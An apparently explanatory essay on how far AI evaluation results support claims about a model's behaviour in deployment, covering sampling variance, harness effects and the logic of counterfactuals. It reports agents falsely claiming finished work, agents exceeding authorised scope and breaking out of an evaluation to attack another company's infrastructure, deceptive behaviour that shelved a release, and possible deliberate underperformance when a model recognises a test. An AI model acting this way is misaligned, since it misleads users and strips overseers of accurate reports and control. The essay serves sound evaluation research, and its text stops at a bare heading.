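# What evaluation reports can claim about how an AI model would behave outside the test

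## What an evaluation observes and what its report claims

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the record against a stated criterion. Most of the models evaluators now test are large language models, which are networks trained on text. They produce text piece by piece, and can also run commands, search files or browse the web when a developer connects them to suitable software. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes, private testing firms and academic groups also test them. The results appear in a report, which may be a research paper, a blog post or the long document, often called a system card, that a developer publishes alongside a new model.

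Evaluators usually run test tasks to learn how a model behaves in deployment, when real users do real work with it inside or outside the developer's company. Their reports therefore tend to mix records of test runs with claims about runs that nobody has watched, and readers can easily miss where one ends and the other begins. How far the test results support those claims is a question of logic and statistics as much as of engineering.

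### Why the same prompt can give different results

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Software then picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, in a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) states that at temperature zero the most likely token should, at least in theory, be picked every time, so the same prompt would always yield the same answer.

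*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because the company serving the model processes requests in batches. The network consists of government bodies from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

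Such variation matters most for agents, systems in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it by testing three models, each in two software set-ups and at two temperatures. They ran every combination ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a combination's best and worst passes. One model at temperature zero solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst pass and 25.2% on its best. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the early differences then grew into different strategies.

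They also found that one agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. On about 37% of the tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so an evaluator who ran each task once would have recorded a success or a failure partly by luck. A single run can miss bad behaviour for the same reason. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a false statement on a certain task, a single run of that task will contain no such statement 99 times in 100.

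### The model and the system around it

Users always use a model as part of a system, which includes its system prompt (standing instructions that a developer or customer places before the user's own words), its tools, the filters that block certain requests or answers, and any other software around it. Evaluators also have to test the model within a system, because something has to present the task, carry out the model's commands and decide when the run is over. In tests of agents, this surrounding software is called a harness or scaffold.

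The harness can greatly change a result. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect also appears in programming tasks. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding model named Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and about 35% in the other.

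Filters raise a similar difficulty. Testing with them off shows how the model behaves without protection, which is useful to know, but customers will use the system with them on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. It also asks them to name the company that served the model, because the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the network published under the shorter name AAIMES Network, adds the model's version, the temperature and the prompts to the list of details to report.

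These settings, the choice of tasks, and the scoring rule make up the test conditions. Strictly speaking, each result applies only to one system under one set of test conditions, even when the report gives only the model's name.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators ask two rather different things about a model. A capability evaluation asks what it can do. An evaluator might, for example, give a model multiplication problems with longer and longer numbers and note the length at which its answers start to go wrong. A propensity evaluation asks what the model tends to do. Here the evaluator might ask for an opinion on a user's poor business plan, make it clear that the user hopes for praise, and count how often the model gives the praise anyway. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, draw the line in this way: a capability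 shows in how behaviour varies with the demands of a task, a propensity in how it varies with the incentives. (They treat both as dispositions, properties defined by how a thing would respond to certain conditions.)

A system can be highly capable and still have harmful propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours a certain gender or age group. Its allocations will be unfair or inefficient even though it can find better ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, also lists risks from a model's capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, separately from risks from its propensities, such as lawlessness or discriminatory bias (summarised by the law firm BCLP in *The EU's General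 Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

Claims about what a model can do need different evidence from claims about what it tends to do. One unaided success at a hard task is strong evidence that a model can do it, and evaluators of capability often adjust the prompts to get the best performance. A claim about tendency concerns how often a model behaves in some way. An evaluator who pushes a model hard towards a behaviour learns that it gives way under pressure, but not how often it would behave that way without the pressure.

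In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a recent propensity evaluation, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service. They then compared each agent's final answer with the log of what it had opened. They first checked that every collection fitted within the amount of text each model can take in at once, so lack of room could not explain an unopened file. They ran the commercial models in the makers' own command-line products, to stay close to ordinary use, and did not pressure the agents to deceive anyone. The scoring was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough for the file to count as touched. Even so, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly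 claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

Their criterion compares what the agent reported with the log and requires no guess about motive. The example that follows uses the same comparison.

### Three false reports in 400 runs

The example is invented, and simpler than a real evaluation. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 400 programming tasks and runs each of them once. In 3 of the runs the agent reports work as done that it did not do. It writes, say, that it ran the project's tests and that they all passed, while the log contains no test run. When the evaluation ends, the evaluator has:

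- 400 tasks, with a full log and a final message for each;
- a note of the test conditions, including the model's version, the system prompt, the tools and the scoring rule;
- 3 final messages that report work which, according to the logs, the agent did not do;
- 397 final messages in which the scoring found no such report.

The evaluator observed 400 cases and no others, and the behaviour occurred in 3 of them. The behaviour rate, meaning the share of a stated set of cases in which the behaviour occurs, is therefore 0.75%.

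Reported rates depend heavily on which cases an evaluator counts. Smyth and colleagues found explicit false claims of full coverage in 35.9% of all their file-review runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real working sessions, found severe overselling of success (flagrant or with serious consequences) in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counted only failed tasks on one benchmark, among agents that explicitly signal completion, and found that the agents claimed success in 75.8% of those failures. The three figures are compatible because each is a share of a different set of cases.

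From the invented record, the author of a report might draw any of three sentences:

1. "3 of 400 runs contained a false report."
2. "The model rarely misreports its work."
3. "The model would rarely misreport its work in deployment."

Sentence 1 covers only the 400 observed runs, and the evaluator has the logs of all of them. It could still be wrong if the scoring missed a false report or flagged an honest one, but someone could settle that by rereading the logs.

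Sentence 2 mentions neither the 400 runs nor the tasks, so it covers at least further runs of the same tasks, in which sampling might produce 1 false report or 7. Most readers will also take it to cover similar tasks. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, names the two quantities for tests that score correct answers. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The report notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions it has not faced runs from 74% to 89%. Sentence 2 also refers to the model, whereas the evaluator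 tested a system, so the claim extends to runs with another system prompt or other tools.

A cautious reader could still take sentence 2 to cover only work resembling the test. Sentence 3 can't be read that narrowly, because it also covers users who give vague or contradictory instructions, old and badly documented code, sessions that last all day, and tools that the evaluator never connected. Such cases far outnumber the test runs. If customers gave the agent 100,000 tasks a month, the 400 runs would equal 0.4% of one month's work. Depending on how one reads the word "would", the sentence may also cover situations that never occur.

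### Who acts on these sentences

Developers do, when they decide whether to release a model and what to tell its users. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test that the company built after its agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its authorised scope in trying to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI cites this result to support its statement that users can delegate tasks to Astra "with greater confidence". The figures are claims like sentence 1, but the advice to users depends on a claim like sentence 3.

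Regulators also act on evaluation reports. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Few of these people will have seen the logs, so they have to rely mostly on the report's wording.

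If an evaluation report's wording is too reassuring, a developer releases an agent with too little monitoring, a regulator doesn't intervene, and a buyer stops checking the agent's work. The harm from an agent's false report is hard to spot because the person who receives it has been told the work is fine. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* calls such failures dangerous because they spread silently. In experiments by Smyth and colleagues, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. At 100,000 tasks a month, even the invented rate of 0.75% means 750 false reports. If the rate in deployment turned out to be 3%, there would be 3,000, and a company with only enough reviewers to catch 750 would miss most of them.

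Excessive alarm also wastes money and time, though the losses are less visible. A developer may hold back a useful model for months or add filters that hinder legitimate work. A regulator may restrict a product that is safer than what people use instead. A buyer may pay staff to redo sound work, or choose a competitor whose record looks cleaner only because its evaluators ran fewer tests.

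## Forecasts, counterfactuals and other readings of "would"

Whether 400 test runs support the sentence "The model would rarely misreport its work in deployment" depends on what kind of claim the sentence makes. If the developer is about to release the agent, the sentence is a forecast, even though nobody has observed the deployment yet. Anyone with access to the logs can later check it. If the developer cancels the release, the sentence becomes a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that does not hold.

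Most claims that evaluators write about deployment before a release are not counterfactual. The counterfactual ones are about what would have happened if a release that never took place had gone ahead, if safeguards that were on had been off, or if the model had not recognised a test as a test.

### Six readings

"The agent misreported its work in 3 of 400 runs" is a summary of the sample, and a reader can determine from the logs of those runs whether it is true.

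An existence claim asserts only that something can happen, as in "The agent can report tests that it never ran." One case is enough to prove it, so the three false reports prove it for the tested system. Disproving an existence claim is much harder. If an agent misreported one task in 1,000, an evaluator who ran 400 tasks would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no false reports. And what can happen in the tested system may be impossible in the product, for example if the developer adds software that checks every final message against the log before the user sees it.

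A forecast is a claim about cases the speaker expects to occur, such as "In the first month after release, fewer than 1% of the agent's final messages will contain a false report." The events of that month make it true or false, and to check it someone has to keep the logs, apply the evaluator's definition of a false report and count. A forecast without a period or a number is hard to check, because one reader might take "rarely" to mean 0.1% and another 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "forecasting misaligned behavior" in the internal traffic of Codex, the company's coding agent. The section uses deployment simulation, in which a developer replays the openings of real past conversations to a new model and measures its next responses.

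In an open conditional, the speaker leaves undecided whether the condition will come true, as in "If a customer connects the agent to a live database, it will ask before deleting anything." Only cases in which a customer does connect a live database count for or against this claim. An evaluator can wait for such cases or arrange some. If none ever occurs, the claim can't be scored, and philosophers disagree about whether it was true, false or neither.

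In a counterfactual, the condition is false, as in "If the developer had released the agent in March, it would have misreported about 750 of its first 100,000 tasks." Roughly, this is true if the agent misreports that many tasks in a situation that differs from the real one only as much as a March release requires. Nobody can observe that situation, so an evaluator can only run the same system on similar tasks and argue that the result applies there too.

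The last reading is the generic, a sentence such as "The model deceives users" that attributes a behaviour in general without stating how often it occurs. Some generics allow many more exceptions than others. "Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three, and people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although most ticks don't. Since no fixed share of cases makes a generic true, two readers can agree about every log and still disagree about whether the model deceives users. To check the claim, they first have to replace it with a rate in a stated set of cases. Reassuring claims can also be generic. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company cites offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers, but it states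 no limits on the comparison, so a reader may apply it to attacks that none of those testers tried.

### How to tell the readings apart

It often helps to ask which cases a sentence covers. A sentence that covers only finished runs is a summary of the sample. If a single case anywhere would be enough to make it true, it is an existence claim, and if nobody can say which cases count, it is probably a generic. Forecasts, open conditionals and counterfactuals all go beyond the finished runs, and a reader can separate them by asking about the condition:

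1. Is the condition already known to be false? If so, the claim is a counterfactual.
2. May the condition still come true? If so, the claim is a forecast when the speaker expects the condition to come true, and an open conditional when the speaker leaves that undecided.
3. Will anyone observe the outcome? The answer doesn't change the kind of claim, but it determines whether anyone will ever find out if the claim was right.

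A forecast about a released model can be as hard to check in practice as a claim about a model that no customer ever used. If a customer runs the model for a year and keeps no logs, a forecast about its behavior that year is still true or false, but nobody can check it.

### Why the word "would" does not settle the matter

English has two main kinds of conditional. "If the agent finds a failing test, it will report it" leaves open whether the agent will find one. "If the agent found a failing test, it would report it" uses the past form "found" but isn't about the past. Linguists call this fake tense. It usually suggests that the speaker thinks the condition is false or unlikely, and "if the agent had found" suggests this more strongly.

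The choice between "did" and "would have" can change what a sentence means. Suppose a model started to write a dangerous answer, the user never received it, and the developer is unsure which safeguard stopped it. "If the filter did not stop the answer, something else did" must be true, because the answer never arrived. "If the filter had not stopped the answer, something else would have" is true only if a second safeguard was ready to stop it. Philosophers usually make this point with a pair of sentences about who shot President Kennedy. A developer with good grounds for the first sentence could easily write the second instead, and so claim a backup that doesn't exist.

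"Would" and the past forms that go with it don't prove that a condition is false. An investigator who finds a suspiciously short log might argue, "If the agent had skipped the tests, the log would look exactly as it does," as evidence that the agent did skip them. People also use "would" about choices they have yet to make. When a manager asks a safety team, "How would the model behave if we released it next month?", the release may well go ahead.

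In other sentences, "would" marks a past habit or a reported forecast rather than a conditional. "When a test failed, the agent would often run it again" summarizes a habit seen in the sample of past runs. "In August the developer said that the model would refuse such requests" reports a forecast, with "would" as the past form of "will". Evaluation reports can contain all of these uses, sometimes on the same page.

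A sentence can also be counterfactual without containing "would". Sports commentators say "If he makes that catch, they win the game" when the player has just dropped the ball. An engineer reviewing an incident might similarly say "One more command and the agent deletes the database" when the agent never issued that command.

The sentence "The model would rarely misreport its work in deployment" has no "if". The phrase "in deployment" supplies the antecedent, the part of a conditional that states the conditions for the behaviour. The reader has to fill in which system is deployed, to whom, and when. Depending on the answers, the condition may be already true, still possible, or false.

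### How a release decision changes a claim

The table sorts sentences about the invented agent by its release status. For the last row, we assume that the agent recognised some of the test tasks as tests.

| Sentence | Release planned | Agent released | Release cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 of 400 runs contained a false report." | Summary of the sample | Summary of the sample | Summary of the sample |
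| "The agent can report tests that it never ran." | Existence claim, already proved for the tested system | The same | The same |
| "The model rarely misreports its work." | Generic with a vague frequency | The same, though logs from use can now inform it | The same, with only test logs to inform it |
| "If customers get the agent, it will misreport under 1% of its tasks." | Open conditional | Customers' logs can check it | Nothing to score |
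| "The model would rarely misreport its work in deployment." | Forecast or open conditional | Customers' logs can check it, once someone defines "rarely" | Counterfactual |
| "Had the agent not recognised the test, it would have made more false reports." | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |

The agent and the 400 logs are the same across the columns. Only the developer's decision differs, and it determines whether anyone will be able to compare the claim with what happens.

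OpenAI made such a decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release because the model had fallen short of its safety and alignment standards in internal tests, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Rai summarises, and in some tests it had not accurately disclosed what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and criticised how the model told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had sometimes carried on with a project without asking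 for permission. It had also become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

Most of these statements summarise test results, and OpenAI can check them against its own logs. The decision depended on a further claim, roughly that if OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, the model would overstep its authority or mislead users more often than the company was willing to accept. Before 28 September this was an open conditional, which OpenAI could have tested by releasing the model and counting the incidents. Once October had passed without a release, the condition could no longer be met.

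News outlets described the decision differently, which affects which claims were still open. The Associated Press reported a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), while Moon (2026) reported a cancellation in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The Romanian agency Mediafax, relaying Reuters in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, wrote that OpenAI had confirmed it was abandoning the launch and had given no new date. If the release was only delayed, a claim about how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave "once released" is still a forecast, but a claim about an October release is counterfactual. If the release was cancelled, both claims are counterfactual.

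On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the earlier release as scrapped. OpenAI could still release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has little reason to with a newer model on sale.

A developer's staff may keep using a model even if its release to customers is cancelled, so the company, at least, could still check a forecast about the model's behaviour in internal work. A report that predicts behaviour "in deployment" should therefore state whose deployment it means.

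### Warnings that remove their own test

When a developer acts on a warning by holding a model back, it also prevents the events that would have shown whether the warning was right. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the model had no customers in October 2026 and nobody can observe how often it would have misled them. The decision may still have been good, because OpenAI had to rely on the evidence it had in September, and a risk can justify caution even if the harm would not have occurred. But neither the decision nor the absence of harm can prove whether the danger was real.

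Evidence from related models is a weak substitute for evidence about the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published a system card for another GPT-6.1 model, Terra, on 26 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Customers' experience will test forecasts about GPT-6.2 Astra, but it won't show how honestly GPT-6.1 Astra would have reported its work.

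The same difficulty distorts an evaluator's track record. Suppose an evaluator warns that each of ten agents will misreport more than 2% of its work. Developers shelve the eight agents with the worst test results and release the other two, which each turn out to misreport 1%. A critic can then say that both of the warnings anyone checked were wrong. But the other eight warnings had the strongest evidence behind them, and all of them may have been correct, in which case the evaluator would have been right about eight agents out of ten.

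If an evaluation wrongly reassures a developer that a model is safe, the developer will usually release it, and users may then discover the mistake. A mistaken alarm that leads to a cancellation tends to stay hidden because no one uses the model. This makes excessive caution hard to detect, and it gives an evaluator whose advice developers follow few chances to be proved right.

Developers can preserve some of the evidence by writing down a numerical forecast before deciding, continuing to test the shelved model, or letting a small group use it under close supervision. Such a trial would check a forecast about that group, but its results may not hold for the millions of people who might have used the model after an ordinary release.

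### Counterfactuals about models that developers do release

Releasing a model settles many forecasts, but some claims remain counterfactual however many people use it, such as claims about what the model would have done without its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, scored 48% in OpenAI's test of authorised scope. That figure summarises the sample. If someone infers from it how often the model would have overstepped in customers' sessions without those safeguards, the claim is counterfactual, because the product included them and customer use only provides data about the protected system. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0%, also ran without safeguards. If it ran with them, the 0% could partly reflect the safeguards.

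When a developer removes or loosens a safeguard for certain customers, whether a claim is a forecast or a counterfactual depends on the customer. OpenAI states that its results on GPT-6 Astra's ability to write software exploits reflect a special access tier called Daybreak Blue, "not the default production configuration". A claim based on those results can be a forecast for customers in that tier. For everyone else, a claim about what the model would do for them with Daybreak Blue access is counterfactual unless they receive it.

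In a single incident, if a filter blocks an answer the model has already written, the developer can still read it, but if the filter blocks the user's request before it reaches the model, there is no answer to read. In both cases, what the user would have done with the answer is counterfactual.

The other kind begins "Had the model not recognised the test, it would have ...". Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge and skill, but two outside evaluators got different results. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. The best explanation for this puzzling set of results,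 in thezvi's view, was that the model had sensed the evaluation and was less inclined to do well. If so, it would have scored higher had it not recognised the tests.

That is a guess from a pattern of scores, and thezvi also allows that the results may be accurate and the model had made little progress in biology. Releasing the model can't show which explanation is right for those runs, since they are over and customers bring different tasks. This case is also less certain than that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which we know OpenAI did not release in October, because nobody has established that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the biology tests. If it didn't, the condition "had it not recognised the test" was true, and the scores OpenAI recorded are the ones it got without recognising the test.

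## When a counterfactual about a model is true, and which ones can be tested

Suppose the developer of the invented agent that made 3 false reports in 400 runs planned a March release and then cancelled it. A colleague says, "If we had released the agent in March, its first report to a customer would have been honest." No log can confirm or refute this, because the agent never reported to a customer. We need to know what would make the colleague's claim true before we can tell what evidence would bear on it.

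The simplest logical rule for conditionals doesn't help here, because it counts "if A, then C" as true whenever A is false. The developer did not release the agent, so the rule makes the colleague's sentence true. But it also makes it true that if the developer had released the agent, the first report would have been dishonest.

### The nearest situation in which the condition holds

Most work on counterfactuals since about 1970 builds on the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Both ranked possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been, by their similarity to the actual world. On Stalnaker's account (1968), a counterfactual is true if its "then" part is true in the single most similar world where its "if" part is true.

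Lewis (1973) denied that there is always a single most similar world. Two worlds may tie. There may also be an endless series of ever closer worlds, such as worlds in which a cup stands a smaller and smaller fraction of an inch from its real position. On his account, "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true exactly when one of these conditions holds:

- There is no possible world in which A is true. (The counterfactual is then "vacuously" true.)
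- Some world in which A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world in which A is true and C is false.

In the nearest worlds with a March release, the agent has the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the same system prompt. Worlds in which the developer also retrained the model are further away. Because the agent's output is sampled randomly, its first report is honest in some of the near worlds and dishonest in others. If neither kind of world is closer than the other, the colleague's sentence is false on Lewis's account, and so is the opposite sentence, that the report would have been dishonest. Only "it would have been either honest or dishonest" is true.

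On Stalnaker's account, exactly one world is closest, and the report in that world is either honest or not, so one of the two opposite sentences must be true. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. Stalnaker allowed that nothing may settle which world is closest. In that case neither sentence is definitely true, although it is still definitely true that one or the other holds.

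Both accounts depend on judging which facts to hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with an example from W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his brutality or his choice of weapons. The agent's developer faces a similar choice if it cancelled the March release because of the false reports. One engineer may imagine releasing the same faulty agent, while another assumes that the developer would have released it only after fixing the fault.

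Extra detail can also reverse a counterfactual. Perhaps the first report would have been honest if the developer had released the agent in March. If the customer's test server had also been broken, the report might well have been false. If the customer had demanded the raw test log as well, the report would have been honest. All three claims can be true together, and philosophers call such a series a Sobel sequence.

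### Which deployment?

"The agent would have reported its work honestly in deployment" has the same problem on a larger scale. "In deployment" might mean a hobbyist's short scripts, a bank's payment code or a hospital's thirty-year-old records system. On the accounts of Stalnaker and Lewis, only the nearest of these situations count. If a bank had signed a contract and no hospital had shown interest, the nearest deployments would be at the bank, and the sentence could be true even if the agent would have misled every hospital.

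Few readers would understand it that way. Linguists have long discussed a similar puzzle about "or". Most people infer from "If a bank or a hospital had used the agent, it would have reported honestly" that the agent would have reported honestly to a bank and to a hospital. This inference is called "simplification of disjunctive antecedents". The nearest-world accounts do not support it, because they make the sentence's truth depend only on the nearest world where either one uses the agent, and in that world the bank does.

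Some theorists respond by giving "or" a meaning that presents each alternative separately. Others make "would" cover every relevant world instead of only the nearest. Still others keep the logic unchanged and explain the inference by how people talk, since a speaker who meant only the bank would have mentioned only the bank.

The inference can't always hold if we may also replace a condition with a logically equivalent one. "The developer releases the agent" is equivalent to "The developer releases the agent and all the customers' test servers work, or the developer releases the agent and some of the servers are broken." If a claim about a release had to hold for each alternative, it would have to stay true whatever detail we added to the condition, and the claims in a Sobel sequence could not all be true.

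"In deployment" contains no "or", so grammar doesn't settle whether the claim must hold in each situation. A claim that holds only at the bank is no use to a hospital considering the agent. But if the claim had to hold in every possible deployment, one eccentric customer would be enough to make it false. A report's author can avoid both readings by naming the deployment or by claiming that the behaviour occurs in a certain share of a stated set of cases.

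### Hájek's argument that most counterfactuals are false

Even a claim about one exactly described situation may fail. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that chance alone makes most everyday counterfactuals false. Applied to a model and some behaviour X, his argument runs as follows:

1. The model samples its output, so there is some chance that it would not do X.
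2. If there is some chance that it would not do X, it might not do X.
3. If it might not do X, it is false that it would do X.
4. Therefore it is false that it would do X.

Hájek argues that "If someone tossed it, it would land heads" is false of a coin that nobody will ever toss, because nothing determines how the toss would come out. His slogan for this is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". By the same reasoning, "If I were to jump, I would come down" is false, because according to quantum mechanics there is a minute chance that someone who jumps won't come down.

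A very high chance that an agent will do something is not enough to make it true that it would do it. Hájek's argument for this can be applied to the invented agent. Suppose a customer had given it 1,000 tasks, with a 0.75% chance of a false report on each, independently of the others. If a 99.25% chance were enough, then for each task, it would be true that the agent would have reported it honestly. Together, these claims mean that it would have made no false reports. But the chance of at least one false report in 1,000 tasks is about 99.95%, so by the same rule it would have made at least one. Raising the threshold only increases the number of tasks needed to produce this contradiction.

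Hájek also argues that ordinary conditions are imprecise. "If a customer had used the agent" leaves many details open, and he holds that the counterfactual is true only if it holds however those details are filled in. On this demanding reading, a claim about what a model would do "in deployment" must hold whatever the details of the deployment.

He doesn't want people to stop using counterfactuals. He thinks most of them are fine to assert even though they are false, and that they sound true because they are fine to assert.

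### Does sampling always leave a chance?

The argument's premise does not hold for every model setting. Temperature zero is meant to produce greedy decoding, in which only one output is possible. Many systems also discard all but the most likely tokens at each step. Both settings make some outputs impossible, but the false report that worries the evaluator may still be possible.

Computers also rarely use true randomness. Sander Beckers explains in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) that the software calculates random-looking numbers from a starting value, or seed, such as the time of day. Strictly speaking, the prompt, the seed and everything else about the computation then determine the output.

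These exceptions help only if the claim specifies all those details. In practice, a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, and a claim about deployment also doesn't specify the prompts. Even a fully deterministic agent could have given one customer an honest report and the next a false one, and nothing determines which customer would have come first.

### Can a model that might not do something still be one that would?

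Lewis accepted the step from "might not" to "not would", because he defined "might" so that "If A, it might not do X" means the same as "It is false that if A, it would do X." In later work he resisted the conclusion by arguing that an event that is both improbable and remarkable, such as a monkey typing out a dissertation by chance, makes a world less similar to ours, so the nearest worlds contain no such events. Hájek considers a reply of this kind and objects that it amounts to denying that the odd event might happen, which its small chance does not justify. Lewis's reply also offers evaluators little, because a false report in one run out of 133 is unwelcome but not remarkable.

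Stalnaker's defenders deny that "it might not" rules out "it would." On their view, "it might not" only means that, for all anyone knows, it would not. So it can be true both that the agent might not have reported honestly and that it would have. Hájek answers that "It might land tails, and it would land heads" sounds contradictory, not just overconfident. A contributor to a discussion on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog explains this by saying that the two halves can both be true but can't both have a chance of 1.

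If a claim about what a chancy process would do can be true, something has to make it true. Stefánsson (2017) proposes basic facts about what would have happened, which do not reduce to any other facts and which nobody can observe. On this view, the colleague's sentence could be true, but no evaluator could find out whether it was.

Contextualists hold that the conversation determines which possibilities count. Among friends on a trampoline, quantum tunnelling is irrelevant, and "If I jumped, I would come down" is true. Once someone seriously raises the small chance of tunnelling, it counts, and the same sentence becomes false. Karen Lewis's "Elusive Counterfactuals" (2016) defends a view of this kind. Hájek objects that a chance does not go away when people ignore it. Contextualism suits everyday talk better than it suits safety reports, whose readers specifically want to know about unlikely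 failures. For those readers, a 0.75% chance of a false report can hardly be irrelevant, so a contextualist should agree with Hájek that the unqualified "would" claim is false.

### Putting the probability inside the claim

An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by stating a chance in the consequent instead of a particular outcome, as in "If the developer had released the agent in March, each report would have had about a 0.75% chance of being false." Hájek's argument doesn't refute such claims, because the circumstances of a toss can fix the chance of heads even if nothing fixes the result. The claim about the agent may still be false for other reasons, for instance because customers' tasks differ from the test tasks.

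The position of the probability in a counterfactual changes its meaning. "The report would have been 99% likely to be honest" gives the probability of honesty if the condition had held. "It is 99% likely that the report would have been honest" gives the probability that the whole counterfactual is true. Hájek (2014) distinguishes these two quantities. If he is right that chancy counterfactuals are false, the second sentence is badly mistaken even when the first is accurate.

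### Running the same weights again

Evaluators can test how a model would have responded to a different prompt by loading the same weights, editing the prompt and running the model again, whereas historians can't rerun the Korean War with Caesar in command. The weights don't change between runs, and the model retains no memory of its earlier answer unless it has stored notes.

Beckers uses the example of someone who asks a model for its favourite colour and wonders what it would have answered if the question had been about food. The obvious method is to ask the second question now. He calls this the simple semantics and defends it for models that sample as well as for those at temperature zero. If the model received prompt x and produced output y, then the probability that it would have produced y* in response to a different prompt x* is

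P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*).

The left side is the counterfactual probability, and the right side is the ordinary probability of y* when someone enters x*. The first answer, y, doesn't appear on the right side, so on this view it contains no information about what the model would have output for x*.

To test a counterfactual about an agent, the evaluator has to restore both the prompt and the files to their earlier state and make the tools return what they would have returned. If a person took part, someone has to decide how that person would have reacted. To test what would have happened with the filter off, the evaluator has to rerun the whole system without it.

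### From a rate to a single run

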